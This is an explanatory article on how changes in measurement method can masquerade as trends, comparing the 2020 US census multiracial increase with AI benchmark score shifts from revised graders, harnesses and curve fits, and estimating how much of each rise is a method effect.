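# The 2020 Census Multiracial Jump and AI Capability Scores: How a Change in Counting Can Look Like a Trend

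## How a change of method enters a trend

Reading a trend as a fact about the world assumes that the method of measurement stayed the same between dates, which is sometimes false. The US census put multiracial people at 2.9% of the population in 2010 and 10.2% in 2020, but Starr and Pao (2024) point out in *The Multiracial Complication* that the Census Bureau's own yearly survey had found only 3.4% in 2019. In AI, Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the company, which hosts a large public collection of AI models, rescored 3,751 of them on the same mathematics problems with a new program for reading their answers. The average score rose by 4.66 percentage points, although the models had not changed.

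In both cases someone had changed the coding rule, which turns a raw answer into a category or a mark. In both fields, the same short calculation separates the effect of such a change from a change in the people or the models.

### What goes into a race count and an AI score

Since 1970, Americans have reported their own race and that of others in their household on the census, and since 2000 they have been able to tick more than one box. The form has no "multiracial" box, so the Census Bureau applies a coding rule to each person's answers and counts as multiracial everyone the rule assigns to two or more races. In 2020 the bureau changed the rule so that an origin written in under a ticked box could add a second race.

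An AI benchmark is a set of tasks and a procedure for scoring a model on them. WorkBench, a 2024 test of office work, is a typical example. Styles and Miller (2026) ran it again two years later in *WorkBench Revisited*. Its 690 tasks include booking meetings and emailing customers in a simulated office. The prompt is the text the model receives, and the harness is the software around the model. In WorkBench, the harness passes on the prompt, offers 26 tools for reading and changing the office's records, carries out the model's commands and stops after 20 steps. A grader then decides whether the result is right. WorkBench's grader is a program that compares the final state of the records with the correct state, but on other benchmarks the grader is a second AI model or a human expert. The score is the share of tasks that the model passes.

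Changing any of these parts can change the score even if the model stays the same. The 2024 harness had to extract commands from free text, and formatting failures dominated that year's results. The 2026 harness uses the structured command interface that model providers now offer, and those failures disappeared. Styles and Miller also found faults in the grading. On 56 tasks, the grader could reject a correct chart because its file name had a different end date, and some prompts used "more than" where the answer key was based on "less than".

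METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports a time horizon rather than a percentage. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take, and it estimates the times for the rest. It runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

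A two-hour time horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the AI works. AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. A model can also fail tasks shorter than its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Since the horizon comes from a fitted curve, the method includes the curve's formula as well as the tasks, the harness and the grader.

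### The two-by-two table

Suppose that a statistical office measures a population at two dates and changes its method in between. Four numbers are then of interest, because each population could in principle go through either method. With invented percentages:

| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| **Old subjects** | 3 | 9 |
| **New subjects** | 4 | 10 |

The office publishes the 3 at the first date and the 10 at the second, so the reported change is 7 points. It splits like this:

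Reported change = (new subjects, old method − old subjects, old method) + (new subjects, new method − new subjects, old method)

= (4 − 3) + (10 − 4) = 1 + 6

The first bracket is the real change of 1 point, because the method stays fixed while the subjects change. The second is the method effect of 6 points, which comes from changing the method for the same subjects. The same arithmetic applies to AI scores, where the subjects are models.

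The two parts always add up to the reported change, whatever the value of "new subjects, old method", because that quantity is added in one part and subtracted in the other. The published figures alone are therefore not enough to separate the two parts. If the unpublished 4 had been a 9, the same rise from 3 to 10 would have consisted of a real change of 6 and a method effect of 1. To separate them, researchers need the missing number, which they can get from, for instance, a bridge study that measures the same people or models by both methods.

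This argument holds even if the new method is better. If the old rule missed most of the people it should have counted, and the first population's true share was close to 9 rather than 3, the share still rose by only about 1. A better method gives a better estimate of the level, but most of the jump between the two published figures still comes from the change of method.

Statisticians call the point where the method changes a series break, and values before and after it are not directly comparable. Styles and Miller warn of such a break in their own benchmark, where a model's 2026 score cannot be compared directly with its 2024 score. Breaks can also come in small steps. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records five new version numbers between November 2025 and January 2026. One marks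 a tenfold increase in the amount of text a model could process and produce on each problem. Epoch then re-ran a selection of recent, high-performing models under the new limit, so the remaining older scores still reflected the old one.

### When the method affects some subjects more than others

In the table above the new method adds 6 points to both populations. Such a method effect is uniform. Now change one cell, so that the new method lifts the old subjects only from 3 to 6:

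| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| **Old subjects** | 3 | 6 |
| **New subjects** | 4 | 10 |

The published figures are still 3 and 10, and the formula still gives a real change of 1 and a method effect of 6. But it is equally valid to change the method first and the subjects second. The method effect is then 6 − 3 = 3, and the change in the subjects is 10 − 6 = 4. Both splits add up to 7, but they differ because the new method adds 3 points for the old subjects and 6 for the new ones. The two splits can be averaged (2.5 and 4.5), but the result doesn't describe what happened under either method. It is more useful to state which method was held fixed. Here, "real change" means the change under the old method unless stated otherwise.

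The available data limit the analyst's choice. In 2010 the Census Bureau did not ask people who ticked White or Black to write in their origins, so nobody can fully apply the 2020 procedure to the 2010 answers. Applying the 2010 procedure to the 2020 answers would give the other missing count, but as Starr and Pao note, the bureau has not published it.

AI researchers tend to have the opposite cell, old models scored on the new version of a test, because old models often remain available. On WorkBench, the best published score rose 55 points, from 43% for GPT-4 in 2024 to 98% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026. Styles and Miller ran GPT-4 again on both versions, sampling it the same way each time, and got 49% on the old one and 57% on the corrected one. So 41 of the 55 points are the difference between GPT-4 and Fable 5 on the corrected version, and 8 come from the corrections. The remaining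 6 are the difference between GPT-4's 2024 run and its re-run on the same version. Styles and Miller do not explain those, but the new harness may be responsible. Most of the rise therefore remains when both models are scored on the corrected version, though the tasks have been public since 2024 and newer models may have memorised some answers.

A change in scoring often affects AI models unevenly because they fail for different reasons. Hugging Face's old marking program took each answer from a fixed closing sentence. DeepSeek's models usually put their answers in a typeset box instead, which the program could not read. With the new program, the DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled and the Qwen models' scores more than doubled. Hugging Face puts the average gain at 61 problems out of 1,324.

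FrontierMath provides a nearly full table of real scores for an older and a newer model on two versions of a benchmark. Epoch released the second version in June 2026 after an audit. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 of the original 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part, as corrected and 7 as removed. On the old version, GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025, scored 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026). On the second version, GPT-5 Pro scored 20% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5 Pro*), and GPT-5.5 scored about 75% (The Decoder, *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, 2026).

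| | Old Tier 4 | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5 Pro** | 13% | 20% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 35% | about 75% |

The older model gained 7 points and the newer one about 40, so the gap between them grew from 22 points to about 55. Some unevenness is to be expected, because repairing a faulty problem helps only a model that can solve the repaired problem.

The four cells do not share a harness, however. Epoch tested GPT-5 Pro on the old version by hand, through the web app, and the old GPT-5.5 figure comes from OpenAI's own announcement. A rough count suggests that these differences may explain a small part of GPT-5.5's gain. Epoch excludes two public Tier 4 problems from its tests, leaving 48 in the old version and 41 in the new. GPT-5.5's old score of 35.4% fits 17 right answers out of 48. If it kept all 17 and also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would reach 29 out of 41, or 71%. The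 reported score is 75%, so a problem or two must come from the run settings or from chance. The figures for GPT-5 Pro rest on even fewer right answers, about 6 on the old version and 8 on the new, and a repair to the grader in January 2026 had already added one of the extra two.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced at launch that the new version "shows a significant increase in AI math capabilities", and explains that scores are higher across the board after the corrections. When an unchanged model scores higher on the corrected problems, it is because the old version understated its ability, not because its ability increased. Fable 5's 13-point lead over GPT-5.5, by contrast, comes from comparing two models on the same version with the same harness, so no change of method contributes to it.

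### Steps and slopes

With more than two dates, the difference between uniform and uneven effects shows up in the shape of the trend. Take a quantity that rises by 1 a year under the old method, and let the new method come in at year 4:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old method throughout** | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| **New method from year 4, uniform effect (6 each year)** | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
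| **New method from year 4, uneven effect (6, then 8, then 10)** | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 | 15 | 18 |

A uniform effect adds a single step to the series, which jumps by 7 between years 3 and 4 and then keeps rising by 1 a year. An analyst who knows the size of the method effect from any one year can recover the old line by subtracting 6 from every value from year 4 onward.

An uneven effect creates a step and also changes the slope. After year 4 the series rises by 3 a year, where the old method would have shown a rise of 1. Subtracting 6 from every later value removes the step but leaves the steeper slope. The change in slope is easy to miss because the figures for years 4 to 6 all come from the new method and look comparable. They are comparable in the sense that 3 a year is the correct growth under that method. Whether 3 or 1 is the better description depends on which method tracks the underlying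 quantity more accurately, and that can't be determined from the series alone.

Whether a method effect is uniform also depends on the scale. Researchers usually plot time horizons on a scale where each doubling takes up the same distance, because they care about growth rates. On that scale, an effect is uniform if it multiplies every horizon by the same factor. A new method that added ten minutes to every horizon would turn 5 minutes into 15 and 200 minutes into 210, so the growth rate would appear to fall.

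METR's revision of its time horizon estimates changed the slope in this way. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and switched to a different harness. METR recalculated the horizons of 14 models. One version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, so GPT-5's horizon went from about 16 times as long as that version of GPT-4's to about 59 times. For models since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. The two estimates use slightly different sets of models and have wide margins of error, but METR attributes the faster trend to the lower figures for old models and the higher ones for recent models. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

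About five weeks later, in March 2026, a correction to the curve-fitting formula had the opposite effect. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less, which makes the measured growth somewhat slower.

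## How the 2020 census coded written-in origins

The Census Bureau also changed several parts of its method at once. The headline figures come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *2020 Census Illuminates Racial and Ethnic Composition of the Country*, which accompanied the first race counts in August 2021:

| | 2010 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two or more races** | 9.0 million (2.9%) | 33.8 million (10.2%) | +276% |
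| **Of these, White and Some Other Race** | about 1.7 million | 19.3 million | +17.6 million |
| **White alone** | 223.6 million (72.4%) | 204.3 million (61.6%) | −8.6% |

"White alone" covers people whom the bureau classified only as White. "Some Other Race" covers answers outside the five federal race groups. The 276% is the growth in the number of multiracial people. Their share of the population grew slightly less, to about 3.5 times its 2010 level, because the total population also grew.

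The American Community Survey (ACS), the yearly survey that put the multiracial share at 3.4% in 2019, still used the 2010 form and coding that year. *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), a review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reports that the survey counted 72.0% of people as White alone in 2019. Both shares were close to those of 2010.

Most of the change was among Hispanic people. The number of multiracial Hispanics rose by 17.3 million, from 3.0 million to 20.3 million, out of a total multiracial increase of 24.8 million. The number of Hispanics classified as White alone fell from 26.7 million to 12.6 million, which was nearly three quarters of the decline in the White alone population.

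### Changes to the form

The 2010 race question had checkboxes and a few write-in lines, which were for American Indian or Alaska Native tribes, other Asian groups, other Pacific Islander groups and Some Other Race. The White and Black categories had only checkboxes.

For 2020, the bureau added a write-in line under each of those two boxes, with six example origins, and told everyone to tick one or more boxes "AND print origins". It also changed the instruction beside Some Other Race from "Print race" to "Print race or origin". Jensen and Jones point out in *Measuring the Racial and Ethnic Composition and Diversity of the United States* that this was the first census in which people could write in details for every category.

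People used the new lines heavily. Jones, Ramirez and Marks (2021), in *Improvements to Race and Ethnicity Coding in the 2020 Census*, count 37.7 million write-in responses to the race question in 2010, about one for every eight residents, and 335.5 million in 2020, slightly more than one per resident. Write-in responses to the separate question about Hispanic origin, which already had a line in 2010, fell from 17.1 million to 15.0 million.

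The bureau also let people answer online in 2020, which it had not done in 2010. Online respondents wrote the most. According to the National Academies, there were 8.7 online write-in responses for each online respondent who only ticked boxes, and 11.8 among Hispanics. Hispanic people answered online less often than the population as a whole, and the panel thinks the multiracial count would probably have risen further if they had done so at the same rate.

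### Changes to the coding

The Census Bureau captured the text of each write-in response and gave every group named in it a numeric code. Each code belonged to one of six categories: the five federal race groups and Some Other Race. The bureau then combined these categories with those from the ticked boxes and counted anyone with at least two different categories as multiracial. About 99% of write-in responses matched an entry in a master file and were coded automatically. Staff at a processing centre coded the rest.

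The U.S. Census Bureau's *Improvements to the 2020 Census Race and Hispanic Origin Question Designs* sets out what changed:

| | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| **Characters captured per line** | 30 | 200 |
| **Codes per line** | up to 2 | up to 6 |
| **Code lists** | one for race, one for Hispanic origin | one combined list |
| **More than two groups on a race line** | race groups before Hispanic origins | left to right, no priority |

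A code adds a race only if it belongs to a category that the person doesn't already have. Someone who ticked White and wrote "English, German, Irish" in 2020 got three codes, but all three belong to White. The bureau also added many White and Black groups to its code list, but these subdivide existing categories and don't create new ones.

The Hispanic question shows how much this last step matters. The bureau gives the example of someone who answers that question by writing Black, Colombian and Peruvian. In 2020 the bureau coded all three, but the federal standards classify a person as either Hispanic or not, so the official tables count this person as Hispanic and the extra codes don't change the count. The census found 18.7% of the population to be Hispanic in 2020, compared with 18.4% in the 2019 ACS.

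### Why Hispanic origins count as Some Other Race

The Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, sets the standards for federal race data. Its 1997 standards, which still applied in 2020, name five race groups: White, Black, Asian, American Indian or Alaska Native, and Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander. They treat Hispanic origin as an ethnicity, and a Hispanic person may be of any race. Someone who writes "Mexican" under the race question therefore hasn't named any of the five groups.

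Congress requires the census to offer a sixth category, Some Other Race. According to Jensen and Jones, it was meant for Hispanics who may not see themselves in the federal race groups. When people write a Hispanic origin under the race question, the bureau codes it as Some Other Race. By 2020, counting everyone who was in it alone or in combination with another race, the category had become the second largest after White, and 45.3 million of its 49.9 million people were Hispanic.

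The bureau had expected to avoid much of this. In its tests, a single question on race and ethnicity, with "Hispanic" as one of the boxes, worked better than two questions, and Some Other Race almost disappeared. The Office of Management and Budget did not approve the change, and in December 2017 the bureau announced it would keep two questions.

### What happened to Hispanic origins in 2010

The 2010 rule put race groups before Hispanic origins only when a line named more than two groups. Jones and colleagues, who work at the bureau, give the two-code limit as the reason for this priority. A Hispanic origin written on its own under race was within the limit, so the bureau did not ignore it.

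The 2010 results confirm this. *Race Reporting Among Hispanics* (Ríos, Romero and Ramírez, 2014) uses the bureau's internal files on the 47.6 million people reported as Hispanic by themselves or their household. Of these, 14.5 million were in Some Other Race alone. The most common codes in that group were Mexican (6.4 million), Hispanic (3.3 million), Latin American (1.5 million) and Puerto Rican (0.5 million). Another 1.8 million people were in both a federal race group and Some Other Race, so this kind of multiracial classification already existed in 2010. CTData's *Recent and Proposed Changes in How the Census Bureau Collects and Processes*, a guide for users of Connecticut's statistics, dates the practice to at least 2000.

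The 2010 race list had only a limited set of codes for Hispanic groups. It could lose detail, for instance by putting a small nationality under a general code, but the examples above show that the general codes also led to Some Other Race.

For the largest group of newly multiracial people, the rule for classifying what they wrote predated 2020. The write-in line under White was new, and it collected text from people who had previously only ticked a box. The National Academies likewise attribute the swing among Hispanics to the combination of the old rule and the new line. The higher limits on characters and codes matter mainly for people who write more than one word.

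The new line could not affect all Hispanic groups equally, so the method effect in the two-by-two table is uneven. Ríos and colleagues found that 89% of Cubans and 85% of Argentineans had reported only federal race groups in 2010, probably by ticking White in most cases. Among Salvadorans the figure was 37%, and another 43% had reported Some Other Race alone. In 2020, a Cuban who ticked White and wrote "Cuban" was counted under two races, while a Salvadoran who ticked only Some Other Race and wrote "Salvadoran" was counted under one.

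### Running answers through both rules

The change in coding rules alone, with no change to the form, could change how some answers were counted. The bureau gives the example of a person who writes Cuban, Thai and Filipino on one line of the race question, with Cuban first. In 2010 the bureau had room for two codes and gave race groups priority, so it coded Thai and Filipino, dropped Cuban, and counted the person as Asian. In 2020 it coded all three and counted the person as Asian and Some Other Race.

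Either change alone would have reclassified this person. With six codes, the census can record all three groups without a priority rule. With two codes taken from left to right, it records Cuban and Thai, which also gives the person two races. It therefore makes no sense to ask what share of the reclassification came from each change.

The bureau's other example is a 59-character response, "Mexican American Indian and Portuguese and African American". In 2010 the bureau captured only the first 30 characters, which end at "and Po", so it did not code Portuguese or African American. In 2020 it captured and coded the whole response. Allowing more codes without capturing more characters would not have helped, because the missing words would still have been cut off before coding.

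The form also matters for people who tick only White or only Black. The table below assumes that in 2010 they would have ticked the same box and written nothing, because that box had no write-in line then.

| Box ticked | Written under it in 2020 | 2010 result | 2020 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | German | White | White |
| White | Lebanese | White | White |
| White | Argentinean | White | White and Some Other Race |
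| White | South African | White | White and Black |
| White | Cherokee | White | White and American Indian or Alaska Native |
| Black | Jamaican | Black | Black |
| Black | Guyanese | Black | Black and Some Other Race |

Starr and Pao discuss the results for Argentinean, South African and Cherokee. Those for Jamaican and Guyanese show how fine the distinctions can be. The bureau codes Jamaican as Black wherever on the race question someone writes it. It codes Guyanese as Some Other Race because, as the NYC Population Division's *New York City’s Burgeoning Multiracial Population* (2023) explains, that origin does not suggest one definite race. It also codes Trinidadian as Black, but Bermudan and Aruban as Some Other Race. Two people who tick the same box and each write in one Caribbean country can therefore be counted differently, one as multiracial and the other not.

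Starr and Pao describe the rule too broadly when they write that it treated all African origins as Black, and that White people with any family origins outside Europe now seem to count as multiracial. The federal definition of White includes the Middle East and North Africa, so someone who ticks White and writes "Egyptian" is counted as White alone. The NYC Population Division also lists Cabo Verdean, Comorian and Mauritanian under Some Other Race, so a White person who writes one of these is counted as multiracial, but with Some Other Race instead of Black as the second race. Their description is right for "South African", which was coded as Black even though, as they note, many South Africans in the United States are white.

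The Cherokee case is harder to interpret than the Argentinean one. The 2010 form already had a line for a tribe, and a person could tick both White and American Indian. The number of non-Hispanic people in that combination rose by 2.3 million over the decade. Some may have ticked both boxes for the first time, and others may have ticked White and written a tribe beneath it. The National Academies note that nobody has analysed whether the second group meant to report a second race or to give a more detailed origin.

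The number of non-Hispanics counted as both White and Some Other Race also grew by 2.1 million, and the panel has no ready explanation. It mentions that some non-Hispanic origins, such as Brazilian, are coded as Some Other Race. The detailed counts are consistent with this coding contributing to the growth. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases 2020 Census Population for More Than 200 New Detailed Race and Ethnicity Groups* (2023) lists 524,382 Brazilian responses alone or in combination, of which only 145,180 were Brazilian alone. People who ticked White and wrote "Brazilian" would appear in the larger number but not the smaller, but so would people with one Brazilian parent. Brazilians are also too few to account for most of the 2.1 million.

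Another possible source is people who said they were not Hispanic and then wrote a Latin American origin under White. Accounts conflict on how the bureau handled them. The National Academies, relying on a demographer's notes of conversations with bureau staff, report that the bureau changed their ethnicity to Hispanic. CTData, citing the bureau's Racial Statistics Branch, reports that the bureau did not change valid answers to the Hispanic question. If CTData is right, these people are part of the unexplained 2.1 million. The total multiracial count is the same either way, because the bureau added Some Other Race for the written origin regardless of the person's ethnicity.

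### What rose by 276%

The number of people whom the U.S. Census Bureau classified in two or more races rose by 276%. The bureau describes them as people who "reported multiple races", which suggests that they ticked more than one box. Many may have, but a person can also be classified this way by ticking one box and writing in an origin that the bureau codes to another race, or by writing in origins from two races without ticking any box.

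A person could also tick two boxes and be counted as one race. The bureau always kept a ticked box for a federal race group, even if the written origin did not fit it, but it did not always keep Some Other Race. If the write-in on that line pointed to a federal group, the bureau assigned that group and deleted Some Other Race. Someone who ticked White and Some Other Race and wrote "Polish" on the Some Other Race line would be counted as White alone. For the federal groups, though, written origins could only add races, so mismatches between box and origin raised the multiracial count and did not cancel out.

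Some people did not answer the race question. The bureau fills such gaps from an earlier census or survey, from other members of the household or, as a last resort, from neighbours. It did this for 9.2% of people in 2020, up from 4.1% in 2010, excluding those for whom it had no personal details. These gaps cannot explain the jump. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Racial Identification for the Self-Reported Hispanic or Latino Population* separates out Hispanics who did not answer the race question, and the number of Hispanics with two or more races still rose from 2.6 million to 18.6 million.

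That table also describes people as reporting two or more races when some may have ticked one box and written in one origin. CTData found no published count of how many people ticked several boxes in 2020. The bureau said in 2021 that it expected the changes in the race figures to be "largely" due to the new design and coding, but it didn't give a number.

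## How much of the multiracial increase came from the new method

Since the Census Bureau gave no number, outside researchers have tried to estimate one. They had three explanations to weigh, and all three could be partly true. More multiracial people may have been born or moved to the United States, people already living there may have begun to describe themselves differently, or the new form and coding may have reclassified people who had not changed. Each would leave a different pattern:

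| Explanation | Ages most affected | Timing | Surveys that kept the old method |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Births and migration** | mainly the young | gradual | similar rise |
| **Changed identity** | probably the young | gradual | similar rise, if the form allows the answer |
| **New method** | all ages | jump in 2020 | no jump |

The first two explanations are reasonable. Starr and Pao note that births to parents of different races are rising, and that earlier research found people changing their race answers from one census to the next. The disagreement is about how much these changes could have contributed to the increase.

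Hispanic people account for 17.3 million of the additional multiracial people, or 70% of the total rise, so any explanation has to work for them. Population growth explains very little of this increase. According to the National Academies, the Hispanic population grew from 50.5 million in 2010 to 62.1 million in 2020. If the multiracial share had stayed at 6.0%, the number of multiracial Hispanic people would have grown by only about 0.7 million, but the share rose to 32.7%.

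### Growth by age

The number of multiracial people aged 65 or over rose by almost 700% between 2010 and 2020. It rose by more than 450% among those aged 45 to 64, and by less among younger groups. Starr and Pao find it implausible that older people took up a multiracial identity at many times the rate of the young. In the previous decade, the increase had been larger among younger people.

The percentage increases make the contrast look stronger than it is, because few older people were multiracial to begin with. If a new method added 7 percentage points to every age group, a group that started at 1% would rise by 700%, to 8%, while a group that started at 5% would rise by 140%, to 12%. So the figures don't show that the new method affected older people more.

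The figures for older adults are evidence against births as the main cause, since everyone who was 65 in 2020 was already 55 in 2010. They are weaker evidence against a change in how people identify, which can happen at any age. The speed of the increase is better evidence against that explanation.

### The surveys before and after the change

The ACS switched to the new form and coding in 2020, and its multiracial share rose from 3.4% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2020, according to the National Academies. The White alone share fell from 72.0% to 62.7%, while the Hispanic share barely changed. It seems unlikely that births, migration or changes in identity more than tripled the multiracial population in one year, and that this happened to be the year the method changed.

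The pandemic disrupted the 2020 survey, so Starr and Pao compared 2019 with 2021. They looked at three groups for which the new method should have had a visible effect.

Among Hispanics, the number counted as White alone fell by about two thirds in those two years, while the number counted as White and Some Other Race rose about eightfold. The new method would produce this pattern if many people ticked White and wrote a Latin American origin under it.

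The second group was people with Kenyan, South African or Zimbabwean ancestry. All three countries have White populations that date from colonial rule. The number of people in this group counted as White alone fell sharply, and the number counted as both Black and White rose sharply. The group is too small to affect the national total, but the other explanations can hardly account for this shift. White South Africans' ancestry had not changed, and probably few of them had begun to think of themselves as Black.

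The third case concerns American Indians and Alaska Natives. By 2021, unlike in 2019, more people were counted as both White and Native than as Native alone. Starr and Pao also point out that Oklahoma had the largest percentage increase in multiracial people of any state in the 2020 census, followed by Alaska and Arkansas. They suspect that much of this came from people writing in the name of a tribe, though the figures would look the same if more people had ticked both boxes.

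### Recoding the new answers to resemble the old

Ventura and Flores (2025), in *The “Rise” of Multiracials*, tried to estimate what the ACS would have found among Hispanics in 2020 and 2021 under the 2010 method. They could not see what people had written under the race question, so they used the final race categories and the survey's separate ancestry question.

Their adjustment still classifies Hispanics counted in three or more races as multiracial, because at least two races remain after removing Some Other Race. It does the same for people counted in two federal race groups, such as White and Black. The difficult cases are Hispanics counted in Some Other Race and one other race. The ACS counted about 1.2 million of them in 2010 and 21.9 million, or 36% of all Hispanics, in 2020.

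Ventura and Flores used ancestry to classify these people. They kept someone as multiracial if the person listed two non-Hispanic ancestries, a mixed ancestry, or one non-Hispanic ancestry plus one that was uncodable or fell under "other". They recoded everyone else to a single race, so a person counted as White and Some Other Race whose only ancestry was Mexican became White alone.

As a check, the researchers used the Current Population Survey (CPS), a separate federal survey whose race questions stayed the same from 2010 to 2020 and whose processing barely changed. If large numbers of Americans had begun to see themselves as multiracial, the CPS should have shown at least part of that change.

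Ventura and Flores then compared 2021 with 2010 using odds ratios. The odds of being multiracial are the share who are multiracial divided by the share who are not. The odds ratio is the 2021 odds divided by the 2010 odds, so a ratio of 1 would mean no change. In the ACS, about 4.5% of Hispanics were multiracial in 2010, or odds of roughly 1 to 21. In 2021 about 44% were, or odds of roughly 4 to 5, so the ratio is about 17. It is 15.7 in Ventura and Flores's model, which holds constant the decade of birth, sex, income, education, immigrant generation, region and the county's voting record.

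The table shows the ratios for all four groups in the study. The ratios for non-Hispanics were converted from the published coefficients. Each racial group includes people who also belong to another race.

| Odds of being multiracial, 2021 against 2010 | ACS as published | ACS after adjustment | CPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hispanic** | 15.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| **Non-Hispanic White** | 2.3 | no adjustment | 1.0 |
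| **Non-Hispanic Black** | 1.6 | no adjustment | 1.0 |
| **Non-Hispanic Asian** | 1.2 | no adjustment | 1.1 |

For Hispanics, the adjustment removes the whole increase, and the CPS shows no increase either. The adjusted ratio is slightly below 1, possibly because the adjustment overcorrects. Ventura and Flores write that coders in 2010 ignored a Hispanic origin if the person had also chosen another race. But the 1.2 million difficult cases in their 2010 data show that the old method counted some Hispanics in Some Other Race and a second race. The adjustment reclassifies many such people in the 2021 data but not in the 2010 data.

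The CPS is also a limited check on Hispanic identity because it offers only the five federal race groups. Someone who had come to think of themselves as both White and racially Latino could not have reported that. The CPS can therefore rule out a large move towards combinations such as White and Black, but not a move towards White and Some Other Race. The evidence against the second move is the sudden jump in the ACS. Ventura and Flores found that the multiracial share rose by almost 40 points between 2010 and 2020 in every generation of Hispanics they studied.

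### How much real growth is left

Ventura and Flores conclude that the new processing doubled the estimated multiracial share of the whole population by raising the multiracial share among Hispanics sevenfold. They attribute this to coding, but their adjustment removes Some Other Race regardless of why it was recorded, so the estimate also includes the effect of the new write-in lines.

The multiracial share in the 2020 census was about 3.5 times its 2010 level. If the new method doubled the share, everything else accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.75.

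Some of the remaining growth is certainly real. Among non-Hispanic Black people, the odds of being multiracial are more than five times as high for those born in the 2010s as for those born in the 1940s, and the ACS and CPS estimates are close. Among non-Hispanic White people, the difference is about as large in the ACS and larger in the CPS. As younger generations replace older ones, the multiracial share rises even if nobody changes their answer. Ventura and Flores found the same pattern among Hispanics born since 1980, after the adjustment.

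Starr and Pao also accept that the multiracial population is growing, and argue that it is growing much more slowly than the census suggests. They don't give a percentage for the method effect, but the survey figures they cite imply one. Applying the two-by-two table to the census requires the share that the old method would have found in 2020. Either the 2019 ACS share or, in line with Ventura and Flores's result, half the 2020 census share can stand in for this missing number.

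| Stand-in for the old method in 2020 | Share | Real change since 2010 | Method effect | Method effect as part of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2019 ACS** | 3.4% | 0.5 points | 6.8 points | 93% |
| **Half the 2020 census figure** | 5.1% | 2.2 points | 5.1 points | 70% |

Both papers attribute most of the increase to the new method, but the second implies more than four times as much real growth as the first.

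The first row probably overstates the method effect a little. In 2010 the ACS counted 4.5% of Hispanics as multiracial, compared with 6.0% in the census. If the same gap existed in 2019, a census using the old method would have counted about 3.7% of the population as multiracial, and the method effect would account for just under 90% of the rise.

The second row has a larger problem. Ventura and Flores adjusted only Hispanics, assuming that the new procedures affected nobody else. Their estimate therefore includes as real growth any non-Hispanic person whom the bureau reclassified because of a written origin, such as Cherokee, Guyanese or South African. Their results suggest many such people, since the odds of non-Hispanic White people being counted as multiracial more than doubled in the ACS but hardly changed in the CPS. The adjusted total also looks too high. Half of the 11.5% in the 2020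 ACS is almost 6%, compared with 3.4% a year before.

The true figure is therefore probably closer to 90% than to 70%, although the two surveys differ in other ways and neither is a census.

### The case for real growth among non-Hispanics

The number of multiracial non-Hispanics rose from 6.0 million to 13.5 million. The evidence that the new method caused the increase is weakest for this group, and some demographers think much of the increase is real. The NYC Population Division, which studied only non-Hispanics, reached that view for New York City, where the multiracial non-Hispanic population doubled from about 149,000 to 300,000.

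The city's planners accept that the new form inflated some combinations. The number of people counted as both Black and Some Other Race rose from 10,300 to 55,200, and the planners think misclassification of this kind could explain up to half of the apparent decline in the city's Black population. But the number counted as Black and White doubled to 46,800, and the number counted as White and Asian nearly doubled to 76,900, and the planners treat these increases as a real demographic shift.

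The planners conclude that most of the city's increase was real, but their figures make it close. Combinations of Black or White with Some Other Race contributed around 70,000 of the additional 151,000 people, or nearly half. Written origins could also account for some of the rest, since a person who ticked White and wrote "South African" was counted as Black and White. The CPS supports the planners' conclusion most strongly for Asians. In that survey, the national odds for Asians rose by about 12%, roughly half the increase in the ACS, while the odds for Black people did not rise.

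### Following the same people

Anders, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Ethnoracial Transformations*, used confidential records that link people's answers in the 2010 census to their answers in a later ACS. Their sample was adults born between 1920 and 1985 who had Social Security numbers. Because the same people appear at both dates, births and new arrivals cannot contribute to any change.

Of the people who answered the ACS between 2010 and 2019, 6.9% were in a different category from their census answer. Some changed within a year, so part of this is inconsistency between forms. Among Hispanics who were multiracial in the 2010 census, 41% were White alone in the later survey.

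Anders and colleagues analysed the 2020 survey separately because it used a new form. In that sample, the number of multiracial Hispanics was 40 times as high in 2020 as in 2010, and about 80% of the people counted as multiracial Hispanics in 2020 had been counted as Hispanic and White alone in 2010. The researchers attribute the change to the questionnaire and the processing.

The factor of 40 applies only to the linked sample, which leaves out children, young adults and people without Social Security numbers. In the census as a whole, the count of multiracial Hispanics rose a little less than sevenfold. More usefully, the linked records show that most of the people newly counted as multiracial had been counted as White under the old method, as one would expect if they ticked White both times but had a line to write on only the second time. The records cannot rule out that these people changed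 their minds about their race, but they would have had to do so just as the form changed.

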